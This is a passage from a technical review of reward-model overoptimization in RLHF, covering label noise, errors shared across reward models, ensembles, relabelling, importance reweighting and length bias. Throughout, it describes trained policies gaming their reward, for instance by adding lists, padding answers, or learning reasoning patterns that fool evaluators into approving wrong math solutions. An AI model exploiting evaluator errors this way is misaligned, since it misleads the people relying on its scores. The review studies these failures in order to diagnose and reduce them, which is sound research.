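How much real information a bound discards depends on where the bound is set. Viswanathan and colleagues also measured how often four reward models scored a good answer clearly above a bad one. Clipping lowered this rate by at most 0.3 percentage points for three of the models and by 4 points for the other. Keeping only whether each score was above or below the median lowered the rate from 93–99% to about 67%. If the gold reward stops falling when a policy is trained on such a coarse reward, the policy may have avoided overoptimization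 only because it had less information to learn from.

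## Is the exploited error random, or shared between reward models?

The errors have three likely sources, which a limit on their size doesn't distinguish. Labellers sometimes mark the worse answer as better at random. Training runs also differ by chance, such as in which pairs of answers they use and in what order. Other mistakes appear in every run, because the labels encourage them or because similar networks generalize in similar ways. More labels or more reward models can average out random mistakes, but not shared ones.

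Random labelling mistakes make overoptimization worse, but it also happens without them. In some experiments, random differences between training runs explain a large part of the fall in true reward. Other errors are shared between reward models, and a recent experiment found some that language models from four developers largely had in common.

### Random labelling mistakes

Gao and colleagues used labels with no random mistakes and the gold reward still fell, so overoptimization doesn't require label noise. Training their proxy models for four passes over the same labelled pairs gave no better gold reward than one pass, while one pass over four times as many pairs did substantially better, so the models lacked data rather than training.

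Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) reported a seemingly opposite result in *AlpacaFarm*. They collected preferences from several sources on 10,000 instructions, trained a reward model on each set of preferences, and optimized a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against each one. Their simulated annotators were prompted OpenAI models, and in some sets they reversed a random quarter of the labels.

| Source of labels | How often one label differs from the majority | Win rate as optimization increased |
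|---|---|---|
| Human crowdworkers | 35% | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of labels reversed | 43% | Rose, then fell |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% | Kept rising |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | Kept rising |

Reversing 25% of the GPT-4 labels also seemed to produce a fall, though a weaker one. Of the rates tested (0, 17.5, 25 and 35%), this was the lowest to produce one.

The two results are compatible if noise makes the peak come earlier. Dubois and colleagues went up to $n=1{,}024$, or 5.9 nats, and with clean labels the peak may lie beyond that. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. Under best-of-n, they had trouble seeing a fall with clean labels, even at $n=12{,}500$, but saw one easily when a quarter of the labels were reversed.

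In the AlpacaFarm experiments, the judges were the same kind as the labellers. If crowdworkers like long answers too much, that preference counts as quality in both training and testing, so it can't explain the fall in the human experiment. For the GPT-4 labels, the same overlap could have hidden a fall. But in a separate test with human judges, the policy trained on GPT-4's cleaner labels won 50% of comparisons with a fixed reference model, while the one trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, slightly less than the 44% before reinforcement learning.

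### How noisy labels become errors in the score

Suppose labellers reverse each preference with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers are. An answer that would have won a share $s$ of its comparisons now wins

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,s.$$

With $\varepsilon=\tfrac14$, all the shares fall between 0.25 and 0.75 but keep their order. Given unlimited comparisons between random pairs, a flexible reward model would match each answer's share of wins and so still rank the answers correctly. Dubois and colleagues call the noise unbiased in this sense.

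Label noise matters when data is limited. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed at random, a label comparing two answers of nearly equal quality carries only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much information, and the loss is greater when one answer is clearly better. Reversing a quarter of the labels is therefore at least as harmful as discarding three-quarters of them. Gao and colleagues found more overoptimization with fewer labels, so the result for noisy labels is unsurprising.

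The leftover noise causes errors that are shared across answers, rather than a separate random error for each one. A few unlucky labels change the weight that the reward model gives to some feature, so every answer with that feature gets the wrong credit, and a policy can learn to exploit this.

The earlier length example can be extended to show the effect on the gold curve. Let $z$ be a list of independent features, each standard normal under the base policy, and let

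$$V=\theta\cdot z-\tfrac{b}{2}|z|^2,\qquad U=\hat\theta\cdot z,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the reward model's noisy estimate of the weights $\theta$. Exponential reweighting moves the average of $z$ by $\lambda\hat\theta$. If $\phi$ is the angle between $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$, the true reward peaks at

$$\Delta V=\frac{|\theta|^2\cos^2\phi}{2b},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{|\theta|^2\cos^2\phi}{2b^2}.$$

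With many features, the estimation error is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$. If its squared length is a quarter of $|\theta|^2$, then $\cos^2\phi=0.8$. For close comparisons, reversing a quarter of the labels would quadruple the squared length and lower $\cos^2\phi$ to 0.5. The height of the peak and the KL divergence at which it occurs would then both be 37.5% smaller. The decline after the peak comes from the term with $b$, which the reward model omits even with perfect labels.

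Reversed labels also shrink the reward gaps that the model learns, which makes a fixed KL penalty stronger relative to the reward, as squashing the reward does.

Labelling mistakes are unevenly spread. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, are noisy, and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. If the error rate depends only on the prompt and stays below a half, the correct ranking of answers to each prompt survives. But *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the rate depend on the two answers as well, and such errors can bias the reward model. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and labellers err 40% of the time when the better answer is shorter but only 10% of the time when it is longer. The longer answer then wins 65% of comparisons, and collecting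 more such labels only reinforces the reward model's bias towards longer answers.

### Scoring one reward model's choices with another

Accidents of training can be measured without a gold model. Researchers optimize against one reward model, $A$, and then score the resulting answers with another, $B$, which they trained separately. Put both on the same scale and write

$$A=V+S+E_A,\qquad B=V+S+E_B,$$

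where $S$ is the error that they share and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are their own errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy exactly maximizes $A$ minus a KL penalty, the gain in any other reward is that reward's covariance with the policy's weights $\pi/\pi_0$ over the base policy's answers. The same identity holds for best-of-n with its own weights. Covariances add, so if $E_B$ is independent of $A$,

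$$\Delta A=\Delta V+\Delta S+\Delta E_A,\qquad \Delta B=\Delta V+\Delta S.$$

The part of $A$'s gain that doesn't appear in $B$ is error specific to $A$. Any gain that appears in both models but not in the true reward is shared error. For example, if $A$ rises by 6 points, $B$ by 4 and the true reward by 1, then 2 points were specific to $A$, 3 were shared error and 1 was real improvement. The split is less exact for reinforcement learning, which can lead the policy to produce unfamiliar text on which $B$ makes new errors.

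Which errors count as shared depends on how $B$ was made. Each row of the table keeps the differences from the rows above and adds one more.

| Added difference between $A$ and $B$ | Error that now shows up as specific to $A$ | Error that can still be shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Effects of data order and random starting values | Everything from the labels and the pretrained model |
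| Sample of labelled pairs | Effects of limited data and random labelling mistakes | Labellers' biases, quirks of the pretrained model |
| Pretrained model | Quirks of the pretrained model | Labellers' biases, habits common to most networks |
| Labellers | Biases of one group of labellers | Mistakes that both groups make |

In the most thorough test of this kind, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On ordinary validation data for the Reddit summarization task, the 25 reward models of the largest size were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers used each one to select the best of $n$ summaries, then scored the selected summaries with the others. The table shows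 how much of the gain in the selecting model's score also appeared in the other models' scores, calculated from average scores.

| $n$ | Chooser's own gain | Confirmed by models with the same pretraining | Confirmed by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 90% | 76% |
| 8 | 1.48 | 89% | 76% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 89% | 76% |

About a quarter of the gain was therefore specific to one model, and a little under half of that quarter came from the fine-tuning seed. The other three-quarters was real improvement or shared error. All 25 models learned from the same labels, so the shared error includes any effects of limited data and labelling noise common to the runs.

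The share of the gain that $B$ confirms hardly changes with $n$. For the smallest models, the share confirmed across different pretraining runs fell only from 83% to 80%. If the scores of $A$ and $B$ are jointly normal, this share is the same at every $n$ and equals the correlation between them. If $A$'s own errors had a much heavier tail than the rest of its score, the share would shrink towards zero as $n$ grew. The run-specific error in this experiment therefore behaved as though it had a light tail. But $n=64$ corresponds to just 3.2 nats, and errors that affect one answer in 10,000 would rarely have come up.

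### What ensembles remove

Combining several reward models should remove errors that are specific to one of them. Coste and colleagues trained groups of five reward models on the same data and from the same pretrained model, changing only the seed. They optimized the policy on the five models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on human preferences.

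Under best-of-n, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with a quarter of the labels reversed. Among the ensembles, only the plain average overoptimized, and only with noisy labels. Under PPO, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement prevented the fall in gold reward when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which also removed much of the improvement.

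All five models were trained on the same reversed labels, yet they disagreed with each other much more than models trained on clean labels did. Different runs must have fitted the same wrong labels in different ways. Even with clean labels, some of the single reward models led to overoptimization and others did not. Validation loss didn't predict which ones would, since the model with the highest loss was among those that did not.

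Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less favourable conclusion. The table shows some of their reinforcement-learning results for the smallest reward models (220 million parameters), as scored by a larger T5 reward model. "Best" is the highest score at any strength of the KL penalty, and "weakest penalty" is the score when the penalty constrained the policy least.

| Reward | Dialogue: best | Dialogue: weakest penalty | Summaries: best | Summaries: weakest penalty |
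|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −1.31 |
| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

On the dialogue task, averaging over fine-tuning seeds reduced the fall from 1.78 points to 1.46, and averaging over pretraining seeds reduced it to 0.53. Errors specific to the pretrained model therefore caused much of the fall, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles could not have removed such errors. Some of the benefit may come from the smaller spread of averaged scores, which makes the same KL penalty relatively stronger, but a stronger penalty alone wouldn't explain the higher best score on dialogue. With larger reward models, the ensembles that varied in pretraining showed no fall by this measure.

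If run-specific errors were heavy-tailed, taking the median or lowest of the reward models' scores should clearly beat averaging them. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test with the largest models, summaries chosen by the average score won 90.0% of comparisons with the base policy, against 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the lowest score. Coste and colleagues also found little difference under best-of-n, but with PPO and their smallest reward models, the lowest score beat single models on 58% of prompts, compared with 51% for the average. A heavy tail could explain this, but so could errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Consistent with the second explanation, disagreement between the models grew two- to threefold while PPO optimized their average.

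Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested more elaborate ensembles in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, combining reward models from up to four successive rounds of training, each with new preference data. Some overoptimization remained whether they averaged the models' scores, took the lowest score or averaged the models' parameters.

### Errors that different models share

Errors that survive averaging are often easy to recognize. In Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of the policy's answers did, both when it was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained against three of the five members individually. Lists were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so the labels did not obviously cause the increase. The researchers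 suggest that all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way once the policy leaves the training data. Shared error can therefore come from distribution shift as well as from biased labels, and cross-scoring can't distinguish these causes.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found shared errors among models with much less in common. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. For the reward, they asked four language models whether each solution was correct and averaged the log probabilities of "Yes". One evaluator was the policy itself, and the others came from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators rated as correct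 even when the answer was wrong.

Very large rewards cannot explain this result, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. The policy also could not succeed by fooling only one evaluator. If three evaluators are certain that a solution is correct and the fourth gives "Yes" a probability of one in a thousand, the reward is 1.7 points below the maximum. The errors also seem to have been general rather than specific to each problem. In a related run, the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the prompts, and this prevented most of the collapse across all prompts.

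Shared errors may become more common as developers replace human labellers with language models. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a language model's labels inherits that model's blind spots. Reward models trained on the same labeller's output would therefore share them, even if their random seeds differed.

### When the gold model makes the same mistakes

A gold model can also share errors with the proxy, in which case exploiting those errors looks like real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this. Their large T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models it evaluated. When they instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare the answers, they found more overoptimization under reinforcement learning.

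Other experiments carry a similar risk. Gao and colleagues built the gold model, the proxies and the policies from the GPT-3 family, and warn that correlation between reward models may limit how well their results transfer to real settings. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses proxy and gold models from the OPT family, and reports that three output layers on one shared network achieve about the same gold reward as three separate reward models. This may be because most of the useful variation between runs is in the last layer, but a gold model from the same family may also fail to detect errors in the shared network.

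How much errors shared by the gold model and the proxies matter depends on who supplied the labels. In Gao and colleagues' work, the gold model supplied them, so shared errors cannot explain why the gold reward fell, although they may hide a larger fall in how people would rate the answers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' work, people supplied the labels, and a gold model trained on the same labels can miss the errors that the experiment is meant to detect. A gold model can also exaggerate the fall if it scores good answers too low because their style is unfamiliar. Rentschler and Roberts avoided both problems by checking the policy's solutions against known answers. New human judgements are the closest substitute for tasks without known answers.

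## Does overoptimization stop when the reward model is trained on the policy's own outputs?

Reward models can share an error because their labels are biased, or because they all extrapolate badly to answers unlike those in their training data. New labels on the policy's current answers should help distinguish these causes, since accurate labels correct bad extrapolation but biased labellers repeat their bias. In the most thorough study of repeated relabelling, overoptimization shrank over successive rounds but did not disappear. Other methods adapt the reward model without new labels and also produce better policies, but those experiments change so much at once that they support the distribution-shift explanation less than they seem to.

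### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

The distribution-shift argument that Ackermann and colleagues make comes down to one inequality. Let $\mathcal L_\pi(\theta)$ be the reward model's average training loss when both answers in each pair come from policy $\pi$. The parameters $\theta_0$ minimize this loss for the base policy, and $\theta_\pi$ minimize it for the current policy $\pi$. By definition,

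$$\mathcal L_\pi(\theta_0)\ge\mathcal L_\pi(\theta_\pi).$$

Unlimited labels on the base policy's answers lead only to $\theta_0$, so the policy may never reach the best policy however long it trains.

Suppose an answer can contain zero, one or two worked examples, and its true reward is 1 if it contains exactly one and 0 otherwise. Labellers prefer the better answer 73% of the time, as a reward gap of 1 implies. The reward model can only add a fixed credit for each worked example, so it can't learn that one is best. The table shows the credit that fits best for each policy, given unlimited labels on that policy's answers.

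| Share of answers with zero, one and two examples | Average true reward | Best credit per example |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 35%, 5% (base policy) | 0.35 | +0.54 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5%, 35%, 60% | 0.35 | −0.54 |

The base policy usually includes too few examples, so the best-fitting reward model gives credit for adding them. Exponential reweighting with that reward moves the policy down the table. True reward rises to 0.50, then falls back to 0.35, and would approach zero with more optimization. Fitting the reward model to labels collected at the peak would have set that credit to zero and removed the incentive to keep adding examples.

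A reward model that could score each number of examples separately would avoid the problem, because it would learn from the base policy's rare two-example answers that two is too many. But Ackermann and colleagues assume that reward models are generally too simple to match human preferences exactly.

With limited labels, even a flexible reward model can misjudge answers that were rare in its training data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the effect of these errors using the reward model's error on its training answers and a chi-squared measure of how far the policy has moved from them. The measure gives only an upper limit on how much the shift can magnify the error, so a large value doesn't prove that the error grew.

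Relabelling too rarely can fail as well. Suppose a developer relabels only when the policy has reached the bottom row of the table. The credit becomes −0.54, and equally strong optimization takes the policy back to the top row, where new labels would set the credit to +0.54 again. More frequent relabelling would let the policy settle near the middle row. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it after optimization produces the same model. They note that a standard convergence guarantee doesn't apply to RLHF, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimized policy.

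### How much repeated retraining should recover

Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ stages, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. The gain would arise because each stage restarts at the steep beginning of the reinforcement-learning curve and contributes $(d/k)\big(a-b\log(d/k)\big)$.

For example, let $a=1$ and $b=0.4$. A single run reaches its highest gold reward, 1.79, at $d=4.5$, or 20 nats. The table shows the gold reward if training continues to $d=10$, or 100 nats.

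| Stages | Distance per stage | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 |

With two stages, each one still runs slightly past its peak, but with four, each ends before its peak and the gold reward never falls. Independent noise still causes a loss. If the proxy reward rises by 1.5 points per unit of distance, it gains 15 points over the run, and the gold reward gains 5 points fewer even with ten stages.

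Distance here is the square root of KL divergence, so a stage that moves the policy 6.25 nats from where the stage began covers a distance of 2.5. If distances add, four such stages cover a distance of 10 and end 100 nats from the base policy, rather than the 25 nats obtained by adding the KL divergences. Gao and colleagues based the assumption that distances add on how KL divergence grew in their runs, but they did not test repeated retraining.

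The formula does not depend on why a new reward model helps, so a gain of exactly $b\,d\log k$ would be consistent with either of two explanations. The policy may have moved outside the old model's training data, in which case new labels would fix the problem. Or it may have exploited errors specific to one training run, in which case a new model with different errors would also help.

### Four rounds of new labels

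Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, they sampled answers to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy and labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They then trained a new reward model of 70 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Most versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

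In the main comparison, the policy restarted from the base policy in every round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergences, whether the reward model was trained on only the newest labels, an equally large sample from all the rounds, or every label so far.

The runs that used only the newest labels are the most informative, because the reward model had as many labels in round four as in round one. They avoided the collapse, so the improvement did not require more data. A lucky new seed is also a poor explanation for the improvement. The policy restarted each round, so retraining the reward model on the base policy's answers with a new seed would only have repeated round one, and the round-one results already average over several seeds. The improvement therefore seems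 to come from the source of the labelled answers, although the runs with only the newest labels covered just four seeds.

The amount of data also mattered. Training on every label worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did slightly better than the newest labels alone. This is compatible with distribution shift, because a policy restarted from the base policy produces ordinary answers before unusual ones, and the reward model has to score both correctly.

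Even so, overoptimization didn't stop. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some gap between proxy and gold reward remained. In every round, the distributions of the two rewards moved apart again at high KL divergence.

The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy. That policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Their experiment is therefore not a fair test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that a policy can continue where it stopped with $a$ and $b$ unchanged. A better test would relabel before the gold reward peaks.

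### Reweighting the old labels

Instead of collecting new labels, Ackermann and colleagues give more weight to the old pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other, the pair's importance weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_w)\,\pi_0(y_l)}.$$

The average weighted loss over the base policy's pairs equals the average loss over the current policy's pairs, but only if labellers would judge a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. Statisticians call this condition covariate shift.

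In the worked-examples case, when the policy reaches the bottom row of the table, pairs that compare one example with two get a weight of 12, although they make up only 3.5% of the base policy's pairs. Pairs that compare zero with one make up 42% and get a weight of 1/12. The weighted old labels give a credit of −0.54, the same as new labels would.

Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on a toy task in which an answer is a point in a square. The true reward has many peaks and valleys, and the reward model, a network with four hidden units, was too small to reproduce them. With ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's points. Retraining the reward model with importance weights after every 200,000 samples restored its accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

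The toy task shows that the mechanism can work under favorable conditions. The base policy scattered its points over the whole square, so there were old labels wherever the policy went. However, a very small network can settle on a different fit each time it trains, and no reported run retrained it without the weights for comparison.

They then tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and later compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The method retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The win rates in the table are averages over three seeds for the first row and single runs for the others.

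| Task and policy | Base policy | Ordinary RL | One retraining | Two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

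The improvement on summaries is large and consistent, and it also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge. But each time the method retrains the reward model, it also starts penalizing KL distance from the latest policy instead of the base policy, and it restarts PPO's critic from scratch. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately in single runs with Pythia 1B.

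| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| New critic only | 60.0% |
| New KL reference only | 67.5% |
| Full method, one retraining | 68.6% |
| Full method, two retrainings | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, which is most of the 9.0 gained with one retraining and about two-thirds of the 12.1 gained with two. The 1.1-point difference between moving the reference alone and retraining once is well within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points in the main experiment.

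The weights themselves can't have done much in the language-model runs. To keep a few pairs from dominating the training, Ackermann and colleagues replaced each weight $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{0.9+0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}.$$

The weight a pair receives never exceeds 1.0023, however large $w$ is, and it is still 0.95 for a pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely under the current policy. The retrained reward model is therefore nearly the same as one trained on the old labels without weights. Any effect it had beyond that of the new KL reference could have come from a new seed, and the experiment did not include an unweighted retraining to rule this out.

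Their tests of other exponents were inconclusive. Values from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no trend, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. Retraining after every 100,000 samples worked better than retraining after 50,000 or 25,000. If distribution shift were the only factor, more frequent retraining should work better, but they suggest that each newly reset critic needs time to become accurate.

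### Adapting the reward model during training

Two other methods use the policy's current answers without labelling them. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adjusted the reward model after every pass of PPO. Their method, DIAL, trains a second network to distinguish labelled answers from the policy's current ones using the reward model's internal representations. DIAL then changes those representations to make the two sets harder to tell apart, while the reward model continues to learn from the old labels.

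One test of DIAL trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 questions that it should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the model made the right choice. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster with DIAL than in the control and ended higher on held-out questions. However, the control did no extra reward-model training, so further training on the old labels may account for some of the gain.

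Making the two sets of answers look alike can also hide the problem. If most of the policy's current answers exploit the same flaw, they should look different from the mixture of good and bad answers in the labelled data. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a related danger, that the method may match the wrong features and still do well on the labelled data.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method in which the reward model creates its own training labels during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the answer it scores highest is labeled preferred and the one it scores lowest is labeled rejected. R2M also feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model through an added layer. Training changes only this layer and the reward model's final scoring layer. The table gives win rates with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning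 algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The dialogue win rates are adjusted for length.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Extra training on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
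| Policy's activations added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Huang and colleagues' full method did best on both dialogue and summarization. Updating the scoring layer alone helped on dialogue but hurt on summaries. When they replaced the policy's activations with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell to 25.4%, so the activations carried useful information. But the reward model makes its own labels, which can't measure what people would prefer. If it overrates padding, it labels the padded answer as preferred, and the update reinforces the mistake.

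R2M may also have helped for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. With the Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs rose from 72.3% before R2M to 78.6% after. Those pairs did not come from the current policy, so the reward model became more accurate in general. A more accurate reward model would probably reduce overoptimization even if distribution shift were harmless.

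### What else changes when the labels are new

Retraining the reward model on newly labeled answers from the policy matches the training data to the policy, but it has other effects too. It usually enlarges the dataset, and a larger dataset reduces overoptimization even when all the answers come from the base policy. It also replaces the accidental errors of one training run with those of another, which the policy has not yet learned to exploit.

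The new answers are also especially useful for finding the reward model's mistakes, because the policy produced them by seeking high scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that optimizing the policy naturally produces hard examples for the current reward model if, roughly, the policy exposes the reward model's mistakes, the training loss responds to them, and the KL penalty doesn't outweigh both. Labelling these examples can correct mistakes that the reward model was already making on the base policy's answers. For instance, a reward model might slightly overrate confident wording from the start, but this becomes obvious only in the optimized policy's extreme answers. Relabelling would then remove a learned bias, even though the improvement would look like the result of fixing distribution shift.

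The source of the labelled answers can matter on its own. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models trained on answers from the base policy with reward models trained on answers from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both cases, GPT-4.1 labelled one pair of answers per prompt. After reinforcement learning, the win rate as judged by GPT-4.1 was 26.8% with the base policy's answers and 22.4% with Gemini's. Labels on answers like the policy's own were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on better answers.

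Combining both sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the HealthBench score was no higher than with the base policy's answers alone. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that the reward model learned superficial features from the added pairs that the judge scores highly. Extra labels can therefore look more useful than they are when the judge is of the same kind as the labeller.

### The control arms

To separate these effects, researchers could save a policy near its peak gold reward and continue training it with different reward models. Every run should use the same new KL reference and a new critic, since a new KL reference alone helped so much in Ackermann and colleagues' runs. The labels should come from a gold model, so that biased labellers can't cause any continued fall in gold reward.

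| Arm | Reward model | Compare with | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The original one | – | Baseline |
| B | Old labels, new seed | A | Replacing accidental errors |
| C | Old labels plus $N$ new labels on the base policy's answers | B | More data |
| D | Old labels, reweighted towards the current policy | B | Matching the fit to the current answers |
| E | Old labels plus $N$ new labels on the current policy's answers | C | Where the new answers come from |

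Most people who credit relabelling with fixing distribution shift are referring to the difference between arms E and C, which also includes the benefit of exposing the original reward model's particular mistakes. A sixth arm could measure this benefit by labelling answers from a policy that has moved equally far while optimizing a reward model trained with another seed. These answers would be about as unusual, but the policy would not have selected them for fooling the original reward model.

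Arm D is the cleanest test of Ackermann and colleagues' argument because it adds no answers or judgements. The weights change only how much each old pair counts in the reward model's training. If arm D clearly beats arm B on average over several runs, neither more data nor a new seed can explain the difference.

However, a few pairs can receive nearly all the weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for their method that grows in proportion to the largest weight. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes probability ratios that are either bounded or known exactly. For language models, the ratios are known exactly because both policies assign a probability to any given answer, but they can be extremely large.

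A rough measure of the information left after weighting $N$ pairs is the effective number of pairs,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\mathbb E_0[w^2]}\le N e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because each pair contains two answers. With 278,000 pairs, at most about 690 effective pairs remain at 3 nats and 13 at 5 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. If the same threshold applied here, full importance weights would stop being useful at about 2.5 nats. Reinforcement learning often reaches tens or hundreds of nats, which is why the language-model experiments had to flatten the weights drastically.

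Best-of-n makes the test more practical, because no answer's weight can exceed $n$. For $n=100$, or 3.6 nats, 10 million labelled pairs would have an effective sample size of 4,000. Labelling 10 million pairs is too much work for humans but feasible with a gold model. Researchers could choose a small reward model whose gold reward peaks before $n=100$, retrain it with full weights, and use it to select among the best-of-100 winners. For comparison, the original model, a model trained with a new seed, and a model trained on 4,000 randomly chosen pairs without weights should select among the same winners. Researchers could use the last one to see how much accuracy the weighted model loses by having fewer effective pairs.

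### Results that would count against distribution shift

If distribution shift causes the gold reward to fall, the reward model should get worse at ranking pairs of the current policy's answers as the gold reward approaches its peak. New labels should restore that accuracy and move the peak to a larger distance. Shift would be an unlikely cause if accuracy on the current answers stayed high while the gold reward fell. It would also be unlikely if arm E did no better than arm C, because extra data would then explain the benefit of relabelling.

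The case for distribution shift would be even weaker if true reward kept falling at the same rate despite frequent relabelling with accurate labels. Researchers would first have to check that the new reward model had learned from those labels, by testing it on other answers from the same policy. If it had, rare extreme errors would be a more likely explanation, since a few thousand new labels could easily miss them. If true reward kept falling with human labels but not with gold ones, the likely cause would be the labellers' biases.

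If reweighting alone failed, that would be weaker evidence, even with enough effective pairs. It would count against the claim that the reward model is too simple to fit both sets of answers at once. But if new labels on the policy's answers still helped more than the same number of new labels on the base policy's answers, the reward model might have seen too few answers like those the policy now writes.

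## Does overoptimization stop when known biases are removed?

New labels can't correct a bias that the labellers share, so developers have to adjust the reward directly for the feature that labellers overrate. In the closest published test, penalizing such features as they appeared reduced the fall in quality by about three-fifths. But in another experiment, a penalty on length made the policy much less accurate, although training without the penalty had done no harm.

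Researchers have studied length more than any other bias, partly because it is so easy to count.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and compared average rewards within each bin. Longer answers can't explain a gain within a bin. The last two columns show the within-bin gain as a share of the total gain in proxy reward.

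| Dataset | Source of preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Share not due to length | Same, with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | People | 100, 230 | 2% | 15% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes | 203, 257 | 53% | 57% |
| RLCD (dialogue) | Generated automatically | 59, 94 | 27% | 19% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers written before training were as long as those written after it. With the stronger penalty, the lengths overlapped more, but the share was still only 15%. On Stack, the answers were near the length limit from the start, so the policy could gain less by writing longer ones.

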